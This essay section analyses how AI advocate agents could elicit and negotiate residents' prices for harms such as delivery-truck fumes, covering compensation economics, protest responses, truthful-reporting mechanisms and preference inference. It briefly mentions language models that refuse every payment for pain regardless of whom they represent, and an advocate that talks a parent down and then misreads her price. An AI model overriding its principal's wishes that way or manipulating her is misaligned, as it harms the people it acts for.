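Offering people money can even make them refuse something they would have accepted without it. The best-known evidence comes from *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger, 1996). In 1993, the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen was a leading candidate for a nuclear waste repository, and 50.8 per cent of the residents interviewed said they would accept it. When interviewers asked again, adding that parliament would pay everyone in the host community roughly $2,000 to $6,500 a year, support fell to 24.6 per cent. The interviewers then raised the offer for those who refused, and only one person switched to yes.

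The researchers give two explanations. The first is the bribe effect, in which people don't want to be, or look like, someone whose consent is for sale. The second is the crowding-out of public spirit, in which money replaces the civic reason for saying yes. A resident who could see the repository as a burden that someone has to bear for the country starts to see it as a deal once money is offered, and asks whether the deal is good enough.

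Put roughly, a resident accepts when:

public spirit + payment ≥ burden

Suppose the burden is 100 to her and her public spirit is 120, so she accepts without payment. An offer of 50 then reduces her public spirit to 30. The payment and her public spirit now total 80, which is less than the burden, so she refuses. If her public spirit stays at 30, a payment of 70 or more would win her back. Under the bribe effect, a larger payment may not win her back, because it may just look like a larger bribe. Only one person changed sides, which fits the bribe effect better, although the increases may have been too small to win people back.

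The drop in support may have other explanations. The same people answered twice, and they may have taken the second question, which added money, as a test of whether they could be bought. The offer might also have made the repository seem more dangerous, since people rarely pay others to accept something harmless. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed this idea in 2003, in a model where a reward reveals what the person offering it knows about the task. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) consider it ad hoc to explain crowding-out by a change in people's preferences. People whose preferences haven't changed might, for instance, stop doing favours once they learn that holding back brings rewards.

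Later evidence is mixed. In a field study that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. But a 2013 review of blood donation by Nicola Lacetera and colleagues found that 18 of 19 rewards tried in the field increased donations. Zaal and colleagues reported in 2014 that money can raise public support for hazardous sites. Even Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger describe a "compensation cycle" that a developer could use to eventually win a community over.

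How the developer presents the money may also matter. According to swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation*, the companies responsible for Swiss nuclear waste now offer voluntary payments "in recognition of their contribution to a task for society as a whole" and leave the amount to negotiation. That wording seems designed to preserve public spirit, but it doesn't show that residents see the payments as recognition.

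An advocate could discourage the small favours that neighbours already do for each other. Residents who would happily let a nurse drive down their street at midnight may become less generous once every request comes with a fee.

### Adding up a street with 30 refusals

A company wants to run night deliveries past the homes of 100 residents for a year. Seventy name a price, $40 on average, and 30 refuse. Halstead and colleagues list three usual ways to treat people who refuse, called protesters: drop them, count their price as zero, or assign them the average price for similar people. An advocate could also treat each refusal as a veto.

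| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Average price | Total for the street |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | $40 | $2,800 |
| Count them as zero | $28 | $2,800 |
| Give them the average | $40 | $4,000 |
| Give them a veto | none | no sum is enough |

Dropping the refusers gives a total of $2,800 only if the company also leaves them out of the bill. If a researcher drops them but then applies the $40 average to all 100 residents, the total is $4,000, because this assigns each refuser $40.

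If the company offers $3,500, the deal goes ahead under either of the first two treatments and fails under the other two. Paying the 70 residents their $2,800 leaves $700, or about $23 for each refuser. So the offer covers the harm to the whole street only if the refusers would accept that much on average, which is far less than their neighbours would. That seems unlikely for people who objected so strongly that they wouldn't name a price.

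Counting people who refuse to name a price as zero can be a cautious choice in a survey about what people would pay, because it avoids overstating the amount. But when the survey asks what people would accept as compensation, it understates the amount, because it records those who object most as willing to put up with the trucks for nothing.

Dropping protesters has a similar problem. Halstead and colleagues point out that it treats them like people who never returned the survey, who may have had no interest in the subject, whereas protesters may care intensely. Among the olive farmers, the average payment needed was €280 per hectare with everyone included, €250 without the protesters, and €222 without the very high takers as well. Villanueva and colleagues consider it right to leave out protesters because protesters are out of the market. That reasoning works for farmers, because a farmer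 who refuses a contract goes on farming as before, but it doesn't work for a resident who refuses and still breathes the fumes if her neighbours accept.

Giving refusers the average price at least includes them in the bill, but it assumes they mind the trucks about as much as everyone else. If half the refusers would take $40 and the other half $200, the street's total would be $6,400 rather than $4,000.

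### What the advocate can do

The simplest policy is to treat a refusal as a veto. This is right for a parent who thinks her son's health isn't for sale. But if she only disliked the payment system, she loses deals she would have welcomed, and if she was bargaining, her advocate ends the negotiation when she expected a better offer. The advocate should also check that the refusal comes from her and not from the model it runs on, since some language models refuse every payment for pain, whoever they are acting for.

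A veto also affects the neighbours, because a truck can't avoid one house on a street. Krier wants to discourage people from blocking projects with absurd prices. People who do so repeatedly would lose voting weight or pay a yearly percentage of the price they claim, and any group that vetoes a project would have to reimburse the losses it causes. This might work against strategic holdouts, who ask for more than they need. But it would be harsh on a parent who says a million dollars because the system has no option to refuse, since a 1 per cent fee would charge her $10,000 a year.

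The advocate can also look for a remedy other than money, such as an electric truck, deliveries during school hours, or an air filter for the boy's bedroom. An electric truck removes the fumes and may satisfy even a parent who would never take payment for them. A filter is less certain. If it protects her son, she may accept it as care for him, but if she thinks the company has no right to be there, it is still a bribe to her. Someone who was holding out for $30 may have no use for a filter, so the advocate shouldn't assume that anyone who turns down cash wants a gift instead.

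The advocate could also ask about rights before prices. For example, it could ask whether a parent thinks the company should be able to send trucks if it pays, and whether she would feel the same about a van bringing meals to elderly neighbours. Collins and Rosenberger suggest that asking people what they would accept, instead of what they would pay, may reduce protests about cleaning up other people's pollution, because they are no longer asked to pay for damage they didn't cause. That may help with a parent who mainly wants the company to recognise that the air is hers. But it wrongly presumes a willingness to sell if she already knows she has the right and won't sell it, and the high refusal rate for personal data shows that people can also protest when asked to sell. Asking about rights might also suggest an objection she didn't have before.

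Finally, the advocate could infer a price from her other choices. She may have paid $200 for an air purifier, or chosen a cheaper flat on a busier road, though the flat may only show what she could afford. Such evidence could be a useful guide if she is bargaining or dislikes the payment system. It doesn't address an objection to the company, because putting up with fumes from her own car is different from letting a stranger buy the right to send her fumes. Even if the estimate were exactly right, she has still said no, so the advocate could use it to decide whether an offer is worth mentioning to her, but not to accept the offer on her behalf.

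None of these policies suits everyone who refuses to name a price, so the advocate should keep the trucks out while it finds out why she refused. It could start by suggesting changes that don't require her to name a sum, such as a different truck or a different way to pay. If she says her answer is final, the advocate should stop asking and record her refusal as an instruction to keep the trucks out rather than as a very high price.

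### Harms that should not have a price

Krier writes that his system can price diesel fumes, noise or a blocked view, but cannot "price the non-negotiable". He has in mind discoveries that would let one person threaten civilisation, such as an easy way to make a deadly pathogen, and he wants the state to forbid them outright.

The parent might put the fumes outside her son's bedroom on the same list, but Krier uses fumes as an example of what his system can price. He suggests that some community questions should go to a vote, with each person's vote counting equally whatever their wealth. But on the street of 100, the 70 residents who name a price could outvote the 30 who refuse. A vote would protect the refusers only if they had rights that a majority couldn't sell.

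The son has even less say. He breathes the fumes, but the advocate acts for his mother, and a payment to her doesn't compensate him for an asthma attack unless she spends it on him. That is a good reason for the law to set a limit on pollution near children's bedrooms that no advocate can waive, whatever price the parents would accept. Krier himself notes that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now, and a family behind on the rent could accept a low price for polluting the air their child breathes for the same reason.

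## Do people have reason to state their price truthfully?

When the parent tells her advocate a price, the advocate still has to turn it into a report to the delivery company. She may have reason to be honest with her advocate even when honesty with the company would cost her money.

Suppose her reservation price for one truck is $8, a truck's detour is equally likely to cost any amount from $0 to $20, and the advocate posts exactly the fee she names. If she says $8, she gains nothing, because the fee only makes up for the fumes. If she says $14, the three trucks in ten whose detours cost more than that will pay, and each will leave her $6 better off. That is an average gain of $1.80 across all trucks, so she would have good reason to exaggerate to her own advocate.

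The advocate can remove her reason to exaggerate by adding the margin itself. If she tells it her true minimum of $8, it can work out that $14 is the best fee to ask, and she gets the average gain of $1.80 without misleading it. If she has already added a margin and says $14, the advocate will take that as her minimum and ask for $17, which cuts her average gain to $1.35. Economists call the general form of this argument the revelation principle: a suitable procedure can get a person who tells the truth whatever she could have gained by exaggerating.

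This works only if she understands how the advocate uses her answer, and takes enough care over the answer to get it right.

### When nothing is at stake

Early conversations with an advocate would probably be about imaginary trucks. People may then ask for more than they would actually accept, which is one form of hypothetical bias.

*Measuring Values of Extramarket Goods* (Bishop and Heberlein, 1979) compared real offers with imaginary ones. Bishop and Heberlein posted cheques for between $1 and $200 to 237 hunters who held 1978 permits to shoot one goose each in Wisconsin's Horicon Zone in the first half of October. Each hunter had to send back either the cheque or the permit. Another 353 hunters received a questionnaire about imaginary offers. The hunters with real cheques valued their permits at $63 on average, while those with the questionnaire said they would want $101 to sell and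 would pay $21 to buy.

Bishop and Heberlein concluded that both hypothetical answers were biased, in opposite directions. Comparing the $101 with the $63 supports them, since both are selling prices. The $21 is harder to interpret because buyers usually name lower prices than sellers, even with real money.

In the 1930s, the sociologist Richard La Piere wrote to 251 American hotels and restaurants to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 91 per cent said no, though only one of the 251 had refused service when a Chinese guest visited earlier. Owners may have had a stereotype in mind when they answered the letter, but at the desk they were dealing with a particular guest. Likewise, the parent may feel more hostile to "trucks" in general than to the van that brings her groceries.

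Most later evidence concerns buying. John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated their values about threefold on average when no money was at stake. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues kept only studies of willingness to pay (WTP) that had asked the real and hypothetical questions in the same way, which left 28. The average ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.60, but the median was 1.35, because a few ratios were very high (the largest was 25). The bias also grew with the amount. Their simplest model predicts almost no exaggeration for a stated value of $10, but twofold exaggeration at $32.50. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a more recent analysis of 87 studies, puts the overstatement at about twofold.

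List and Gallet also reported a larger bias when people were selling than when they were buying, which would be a problem for an advocate. But Murphy and colleagues found that this result rested on eight observations. Two of them, from the Brookshire and Coursey study, had ratios at least 17 times the average of the others. That study had also used different procedures for its real and hypothetical questions. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, later gathered 86 comparisons from 21 studies of selling. They concluded that the belief in an extreme bias seemed to have come from one study. Most of the others showed no bias, or less than is usual for buying. In their own field experiment, people wanted about the same price for a container of honey whether the sale was real or hypothetical.

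Hypothetical bias is therefore a weaker objection to asking the parent for her price than it first appears. But people answering a hypothetical question about honey can go by its supermarket price. The goose permits had no such price, and the hypothetical asking price for them was 60 per cent too high.

### When the answer has consequences

An economist would not expect people to answer a question carefully if their answers change nothing. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, summarise a theory by Carson and Theodore Groves, who call a question consequential if the person thinks her answer might influence an outcome she cares about. Otherwise, a random answer serves her as well as any other.

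People have reason to answer a consequential question carefully, but the answer that benefits them most may be untrue. Suppose the advocate asks the parent whether she would take $6, then raises the figure each time she says no. She will soon notice that saying no brings a better offer. If she thinks the first figure indicates what trucks usually pay, she also has reason to take it into account. Carson and Czajkowski point out that this alone could make people's final answers follow the starting figure, so people who seem to be anchoring are sometimes answering strategically.

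A yes-or-no vote can avoid the problem. Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz, in *Can Stated Measures of Willingness-to-Accept be Valid?*, adapt the conditions for an honest vote to a group that would be paid to give something up:

- The voters care about the outcome.
- The authority can make everyone give the thing up if the proposal passes.
- They vote yes or no on a single proposal.
- More yes votes never make the proposal less likely to go ahead.

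Under these conditions, a voter who would be better off with the deal can only hurt herself by voting no. The residents of a street could vote on a fixed payment this way, because a truck that enters the street affects all of them.

Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz tested the idea on 202 university students and staff. At the end of a session, each group voted on whether everyone would stay another 30 minutes to fill in a survey for $3 each. In some groups, the majority decided. In others, a coin toss settled whether a yes vote would count, and in the rest, everyone knew that the vote would change nothing.

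| Would the vote count? | Share voting to stay for $3 |
|---|---|
| No | 46.8% |
| Half the time | 63.9% |
| Yes | 69.4% |

People were less willing to sell their time when the vote didn't count. The researchers suspect that many of these people were voting at random. When the vote had a 50 per cent chance of counting, people voted much as they did when it was certain to count. But each of those two groups had only about 60 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

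The same people also took part in an experiment that more closely resembles an advocate's questioning. They first answered a survey about which payments they would accept for an hour of sorting books in a library, knowing that the researchers would use the answers to decide whether to make the group a real offer and how much to pay. They had two conflicting reasons to mislead, because saying no might raise the payment but saying yes might make an offer more likely. Afterwards, 46 per cent said they had mainly wanted better payments, and 16 per cent said they had mainly wanted the offer to go ahead.

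The estimated price for the hour was $15.92 in groups who knew that their answers could affect only the payments, and $12.68 in groups whose answers could affect only whether there would be an offer. Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz suggest treating the two figures as upper and lower bounds. An advocate could do something similar by asking the parent why she gave her answer. If she says she was hoping for a better offer, her figure is probably above her minimum, but someone who is bargaining may not admit it.

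Studies suggest that some precautions make stated buying prices more accurate. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and found less bias when answers had consequences, when people had to say how certain they were, and when researchers warned them about the bias beforehand. Badly designed questions may also explain part of the gap between WTA and WTP. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*, a study of wetlands in northern Quebec, argues that earlier studies of public goods often used questions that didn't reward truthful answers.

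### A procedure that rewards the truth

A vote reveals only whether somebody's price is above or below one figure. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that asks for the price itself. The noise experiments used it, and Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz used it for the real sale of an hour. For a truck, it would go like this:

1. The parent states the lowest fee she would accept.
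2. A random draw sets a fee, which her statement can't influence.
3. If the fee is at least as high as her figure, the truck comes and she receives the random fee.
4. If the fee is lower, the truck stays away and she receives nothing.

Her figure decides whether she sells, but never how much she gets. The table shows what she gains or loses if her true price is $8:

| Random fee | She states $5 | She states $8 | She states $12 |
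|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $6 | −$2 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 | +$2 | +$2 | 0 |
| $15 | +$7 | +$7 | +$7 |

Stating $8 is at least as good as the other two in every row, because a wrong figure can only lead to a bad sale or a missed good one.

Small mistakes cost very little, though. If the fee is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, her average loss is:

average loss = (stated price − true price)² / 40

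Stating $12 costs her 40 cents on average, and stating $9 costs her 2.5 cents. She has a reason to be roughly right, but hardly any reason to work out whether her price is $8 or $9.

Many people also misunderstand the procedure. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott (the economist behind the discovered preference hypothesis) tested it in 2014 with a card that the experimenters would buy back for $2. The card was clearly worth $2, yet only about 17 per cent of people named a price within five cents of that. Cason and Plott think many believed they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale, and so asked for more. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated these errors.

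Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, with cards worth $1 or $3. Only 15.5 per cent of the prices matched the card's value, and fewer than a third came within 10 per cent of it. Prices were more often too high than too low. Results did not clearly differ between people who would certainly receive the money, people who had a 1 per cent chance of receiving it, and people answering a hypothetical question. Real stakes changed the vote in the university experiment, where the proposal to stay half an hour for $3 was easy to understand, but they have much less effect on people who have misunderstood the rules.

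Other procedures have the same weakness. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) show in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs, which in theory reward honesty, discourage it in practice.

People also have to trust whoever runs the draw. Carson and Czajkowski say the procedure can't work in a survey, because nobody can guarantee that the agency won't exploit the exact figures people give. If the parent suspects the delivery company can see her $8, she will expect the "random" fee to be $8.01 and state a higher price.

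An advocate could avoid the artificial draw by using real offers. If a truck's agent commits to a fee before it can learn anything about the parent's price, that fee can replace the random one. The advocate accepts the fee if it is $8 or more, and the parent can safely tell the advocate the truth. This would also be easier for her to understand, since she only has to imagine an offer arriving while she is at work. But the advocate then gives up the chance to ask for $14.

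### What the advocate tells the truck

When the two sides bargain instead, the advocate has good reason to conceal the $8, and the truck's agent has equally good reason to conceal what a detour would cost. Suppose each sends a sealed figure to a neutral computer. If the agent's bid is at least as high as the advocate's asking price, the truck comes and the agent pays the amount halfway between the two figures.

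Let the parent's price and the detour each be equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, with each side knowing only its own. If both bargain as well as they can, one stable outcome is:

asking price = $5 + ⅔ × parent's true price

truck's bid = $1.67 + ⅔ × true cost of the detour

A parent with a price of $8 asks for $10.33. If the detour costs $15, the truck bids $11.67, and they agree on $11. If the detour costs $12, the truck bids only $9.67 and takes the detour, although any fee between $8 and $12 would have left both sides better off. In this example, a deal happens only if the detour costs at least $5 more than the parent's price.

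Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no cleverer procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value. It has four main conditions:

- Neither side can be sure beforehand that a worthwhile deal exists.
- One side's value tells it nothing about the other's.
- Either side can walk away.
- Nobody else adds money to the deal.

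No procedure can then guarantee that a trade happens whenever it would benefit both sides. In the truck example, using sealed figures achieves about 84 per cent of the possible gains on average, and no other procedure can do better.

This is a serious problem for the hope that AI agents will make Coase's bargains work, because the theorem already assumes that talking, calculating and drawing up contracts are free. Faster agents don't help when each side gains from keeping its value secret. Krier suggests using cryptography to communicate preferences without exposing personal data. This could stop a company from reading the parent's price, but it wouldn't stop her advocate from asking for more than she needs.

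The theorem doesn't apply if one of its conditions fails. Suppose the truck's agent had to prove what its detour costs. The advocate could then ask for just under that amount whenever it exceeds $8, so every worthwhile deal would go ahead and nearly all of the gain would go to the parent. If the company could see her price instead, it would pay $8 and keep the gain. Each side would like the other to disclose this information, and lawmakers who required disclosure would have to choose which side benefits.

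### One price for the whole street

Krier's plan for neighbours is meant to make it in each homeowner's interest to state their true price. When a developer wants to build, each homeowner privately enters the minimum they would accept, and the software turns these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes ahead, everyone receives the same clearing price. Krier says that overstating only risks losing the deal, and that "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

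Whether people have reason to state their price truthfully depends on how the software sets the clearing price. Suppose three homeowners, Ana, Ben and Carla, must all consent, and their true minimums are $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. If all three receive the same price, it has to be at least $60,000, or Carla will refuse. The obvious rule is to pay each of them the highest minimum, for a total of $180,000.

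If the project is worth 200 to the developer, Carla can claim 66 instead of 60. The total rises to 198, the developer still agrees, and she gains 6. She risks nothing by doing this, because a price of 60 would only just make up for her loss, leaving her no worse off if her higher claim ends the deal. Ana and Ben would lose the gains of 50 and 40 they would have made at that price. Either of them could also raise the price to 66 by claiming that amount.

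Suppose the project is worth only 150. The software's asking price is 180, so the developer abandons the project, even though everyone was honest and their minimums add up to 90. The developer could instead post a price of 50 each. Nobody can change that price, so all three can safely answer truthfully, but Carla's truthful answer is no and the project fails again.

Two other rules would let the project go ahead if everyone were honest. One pays each owner what they claim, which gives everyone a direct reason to claim more. If all three add 25, the total is 165 and the deal fails. An advocate that never inflates its owner's claim would get her less than her neighbours get from advocates that do.

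The other pays each owner the highest claim at which the deal would still have gone ahead. Ana's neighbours need 80 between them, so she could have claimed up to 70, and she receives 70 for any figure she enters below that. Ben receives 80 and Carla 120. Nobody can gain by overstating their price, but the payments add up to 270.

| What each owner receives | Result if everyone is honest and the project is worth 150 | Can padding pay? |
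|---|---|---|
| The highest minimum | Owners ask for 180, no deal | Yes, if the developer can pay more |
| A posted price of 50 | Carla refuses, no deal | No |
| His or her own minimum | Deal for 90 | Yes |
| The highest claim that would have let the deal through | Deal, but somebody must add 120 | No |

Krier's claim does hold when the owners compete. If the developer needs only one of the three plots, it can buy from the owner with the lowest claim and pay the second-lowest claim. Ana then gets 20 whether she enters 5 or 19. Padding her claim can't raise her payment, but it can lose her the sale. Streets compete in the same way when a truck can choose between them, but the families on each street still have to agree among themselves.

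Without competition, the developer has a holdout problem. Suppose it signs up the owners one at a time, and Ana and Ben agree to 10 and 20. Carla, who knows the project is worth 150, can then demand anything up to 120. Ana and Ben can expect this, so each would rather sign last. Nobody but the owner can tell whether a demand for 120 is a tactic or what the owner would really need.

Agreement becomes less likely as the number of neighbours grows. Suppose each resident's minimum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, and the developer offers everyone 50. The average minimum is 30, so on a large street the total offered almost certainly exceeds the total harm. But every resident must say yes, and each has a one in six chance of needing more than 50. The chance that all agree is 58 per cent with three residents, 16 per cent with ten, and about one in 80 million with a hundred.

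George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that better rules can't solve this problem in large groups. Their theorem assumes that people's values are private and independent, that everyone can refuse, that no outsider adds money, and that the money available per person is less than the highest price anyone might have. As the group grows, the chance of a deal then falls towards zero under any procedure, even if a deal would almost certainly benefit the group as a whole. In a large group, one person's claim has little effect on whether the deal happens, so she risks little by overstating her price. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, the developer would have to pay nearly everyone as if they were the most demanding resident.

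Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition and announce a single price for a factory's pollution. If each resident can block the deal, the theorem implies that a deal is unlikely unless the factory can afford to pay everyone as much as the most sensitive resident needs. Letting a majority decide would solve this. In the example with a posted price of 50, Ana and Ben would outvote Carla, and all three would have reason to vote honestly, but Carla would receive 10 less than she needs.

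### Taxing the price people claim

Krier calls his yearly fee on claimed prices Harberger-style, after the economist Arnold Harberger. In the 1960s, Harberger proposed that owners declare what their property is worth, pay tax on that figure and sell to anyone who offers it. Owners would therefore pay more tax if they overstated the value and risk selling at a loss if they understated it.

To see how well this works, suppose that one company a year considers polluting a street, and that a resident receives the price she claims if the company is willing to pay it. The most the company would pay is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The resident owes the fee whether or not there is a deal. Her best claim is then:

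best claim = (100 + true price − 100 × fee rate) / 2

| True price | Best claim with no fee | Best claim with a 40 per cent fee |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $55 | $35 |
| $20 | $60 | $40 |
| $60 | $80 | $60 |
| $80 | $90 | $70 |

The fee lowers the claims, but it makes only the resident with a true price of $60 honest. Those who mind the pollution less still claim too much, and the one who needs $80 claims $70 and will sometimes have to sell at a loss. The rate that would make a resident honest is the chance that the company would pay her true price, which is 40 per cent for someone who needs $60 and 90 per cent for someone who needs $10. To set the right rate for each person, the authorities would already have to know the price that the fee is supposed to reveal.

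A small fee barely reduces overstatement when offers are frequent. With a 1 per cent fee, the resident who needs $60 claims $79.50 instead of $80. If a developer makes an offer only once in 40 years, the yearly payments between offers add up to about 40 per cent of the claim, so the fee may work better for building plots than for passing trucks.

The fee also charges people more the more the harm bothers them. At 40 per cent, the resident who honestly claims $60 pays $24 a year and gains nothing from a sale, while the one who needs only $10 comes out about $2 ahead on average. The parent of the asthmatic child would probably pay more than anyone else on her street. The fee gets around the two theorems because they assume that people can refuse to take part and be no worse off, which isn't true here. Krier starts by giving the parent the right to clean air, but under the fee she has to pay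 every year to keep it.

Krier's other remedy is to make neighbours who veto a project reimburse the losses they cause. He expects agents to calculate these losses for everyone who would have benefited, such as tenants whose rents would have fallen. But the agents also act for those people, who gain by exaggerating their losses. A tenant who would have saved $50 a month has good reason to claim $200, which the neighbours who blocked the project would have to pay.

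## How would a learning agent estimate the price from a person's answers and behaviour?

Even a parent with every reason to be truthful won't answer the same way each time. She might refuse $10 for a truck on a bad morning and accept $9 the following week. Her advocate needs to estimate her price from inconsistent answers like these. Economists who analyse choice surveys and researchers who train AI on human preferences use much the same method to do this.

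### The random utility model

Both treat a choice as a comparison between two options, with some noise. When a truck's agent offers $x, the parent compares "the truck and $x" with "no truck". If her reservation price is r, accepting leaves her better off by x − r. The noise covers everything else that affects her answer that day. Under the usual assumption about the noise:

P(accept offer x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − r)/s))

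The parameter s measures how noisy her answers are. If r is $12 and s is $2, she accepts an offer of $12 half the time, $14 about 73 per cent of the time and $18 about 95 per cent of the time.

This is a random utility model. The psychologist Louis Thurstone presented an early version in 1927, and in the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed the one that choice surveys use. Carson and Czajkowski point out that the two fields understand the noise differently. Economists assume that the parent knows her own preferences and that the noise is whatever the researcher can't see, while Thurstone held that her judgement itself varies. An advocate that asks the same question twice should expect the same answer on the economists' view, but not always on Thurstone's. When surveys ask people two questions about the same good, their answers are usually less consistent than the economists' view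 requires, though researchers disagree about why.

AI developers know the formula as the Bradley–Terry model. People compare two responses from a language model, and the developers estimate how much better one is from how often people choose it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives the formula from random utility and notes its use in training ChatGPT. But these comparisons don't involve money, so they can't produce a price. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), researchers therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers relied on the meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues for the view that real and hypothetical answers are not very different. That view fits the meta-analysis's median ratio better than its much higher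 mean.

### Learning from one refusal

Suppose the advocate thinks the parent's price is equally likely to be $4, $8, $12 or $16, and that s is $2. She refuses $10.

| Possible price | Probability before | Chance she would refuse $10 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| $8 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| $12 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| $16 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The advocate uses Bayes' rule to fill in the last column, multiplying the two middle columns and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The average of the possible prices, weighted by their probabilities, rises from $10 to about $13.20. The advocate doesn't rule out $8, because a parent with that price would still refuse $10 about a quarter of the time.

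It can then choose its next offer by expected information gain, a measure that *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits to Lindley (1956):

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − uncertainty about her answer if the advocate already knew r

The second term is an average over the possible prices. Measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, some possible offers compare as follows:

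| Next offer | Chance she accepts | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 7% | 0.12 |
| $10 | 24% | 0.24 |
| $12 | 38% | 0.27 |
| $14 | 55% | 0.25 |
| $20 | 94% | 0.04 |

The best of these is $12. The average falls to about $10.90 if she accepts and rises to about $14.60 if she refuses. Her answer to $14 would be harder to predict but slightly less informative. The two most likely prices, $12 and $16, are both within $2 of that offer, so noise would affect her answer more.

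The most informative question isn't always worth asking, though. If no detour on her street costs more than $10, the advocate will refuse every offer whether her price is $12 or $16.

### When every answer is off by the same amount

Now suppose that the parent's true price is $8, but a habit of haggling makes her answer as if it were $4 higher. With b for this bias, the formula becomes:

P(accept offer x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − (r + b))/s))

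Only the sum r + b affects her answers. A parent with a price of $8 who adds $4 will accept and refuse exactly as often as one with a price of $12 who adds nothing.

More questions won't help. If the advocate makes offers close to the point where she switches from no to yes, the typical error in its estimate of r + b is about:

typical error = 2s / √(number of answers)

If s is $2, that is 40 cents after 100 answers and 4 cents after 10,000. The advocate would be almost certain that her price is $12, so it would turn down every offer between $8 and $12, though she would have been glad to take them.

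### Can behaviour reveal what she wants?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her habits and mistakes. An observer sees only her behaviour, π:

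p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner would produce π when given R. One such planner ignores R and always produces π. The result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation. An advocate could therefore predict all her answers correctly and still not know her price.

Suppose the parent refuses $10 and accepts $15. Her price may be $12, but it could be $8 if she is haggling, or $18 if she is too polite to hold out for it. She may even like diesel fumes, dislike money and always choose the option she likes less.

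The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject it by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually would. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given a program for the parent's behaviour, a few more lines are enough to explain it in a silly way. For example, she wants nothing and just happens to act like this, or she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds. They conjecture, with supporting examples, that a sensible explanation is longer because it needs more detail, such as how far a starting figure moves her price, and why it moves her more for chocolate than for wine. They also show that reversing both her wants and her way of pursuing them adds very little to a program, so simplicity can't rule out that she loves fumes.

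Yet people judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and mistakes that they didn't learn by observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and an advocate would need some too. Hardly anyone would object to assuming the parent dislikes fumes. An assumption about whether she is haggling is much harder to justify, because $8 and $12 are both ordinary prices.

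The advocate may also change the behaviour it is trying to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. Similarly, an advocate that talked the parent down to $6 could wrongly conclude that $6 was the parent's true price.

### What weaker assumptions can recover

The random utility model already assumes that the parent's mistakes are noise that pushes her up as often as down. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) relaxes part of this assumption. It keeps random utility but doesn't fix the shape of the noise in advance. This would help if the parent's chance of accepting rises with the offer in some unusual way. It wouldn't remove the $4 bias, because the advocate would still have to decide which point on the curve is her true price.

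Assumptions about the direction and size of her mistakes can at least narrow down her price. If the advocate assumes that she never asks for less than she needs, her price is at most $12. If it also assumes that she adds no more than $5, her price is between $7 and $12. The advocate can then refuse $6 and accept $13, but it still can't tell whether to accept $10.

Other researchers assume that people make a particular kind of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who estimated people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Their estimates depend on choosing the right biases.

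The advocate could also study her mistakes on questions where it knows the right answer. It might offer to buy a card that she can exchange for $3, like those Drichoutis and colleagues used. Suppose she asks for $4. She may be adding a dollar, in which case her $12 for a truck should become $11, or adding a third, in which case it should become $9. She may also treat trucks differently from cards.

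Or the advocate could ask the parent about her reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think her cards are good, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but someone who could see how she decided would know which was true. The advocate can't see how the parent decided, so it has to rely on what she says about it.

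### Adaptive offers and the old bidding game

An advocate that raises its offer after a no and lowers it after a yes is playing what survey researchers call a bidding game. Davis used one with visitors to the Maine woods. Researchers soon found that people's final answers depended on the first amount suggested, a problem they called starting-point bias.

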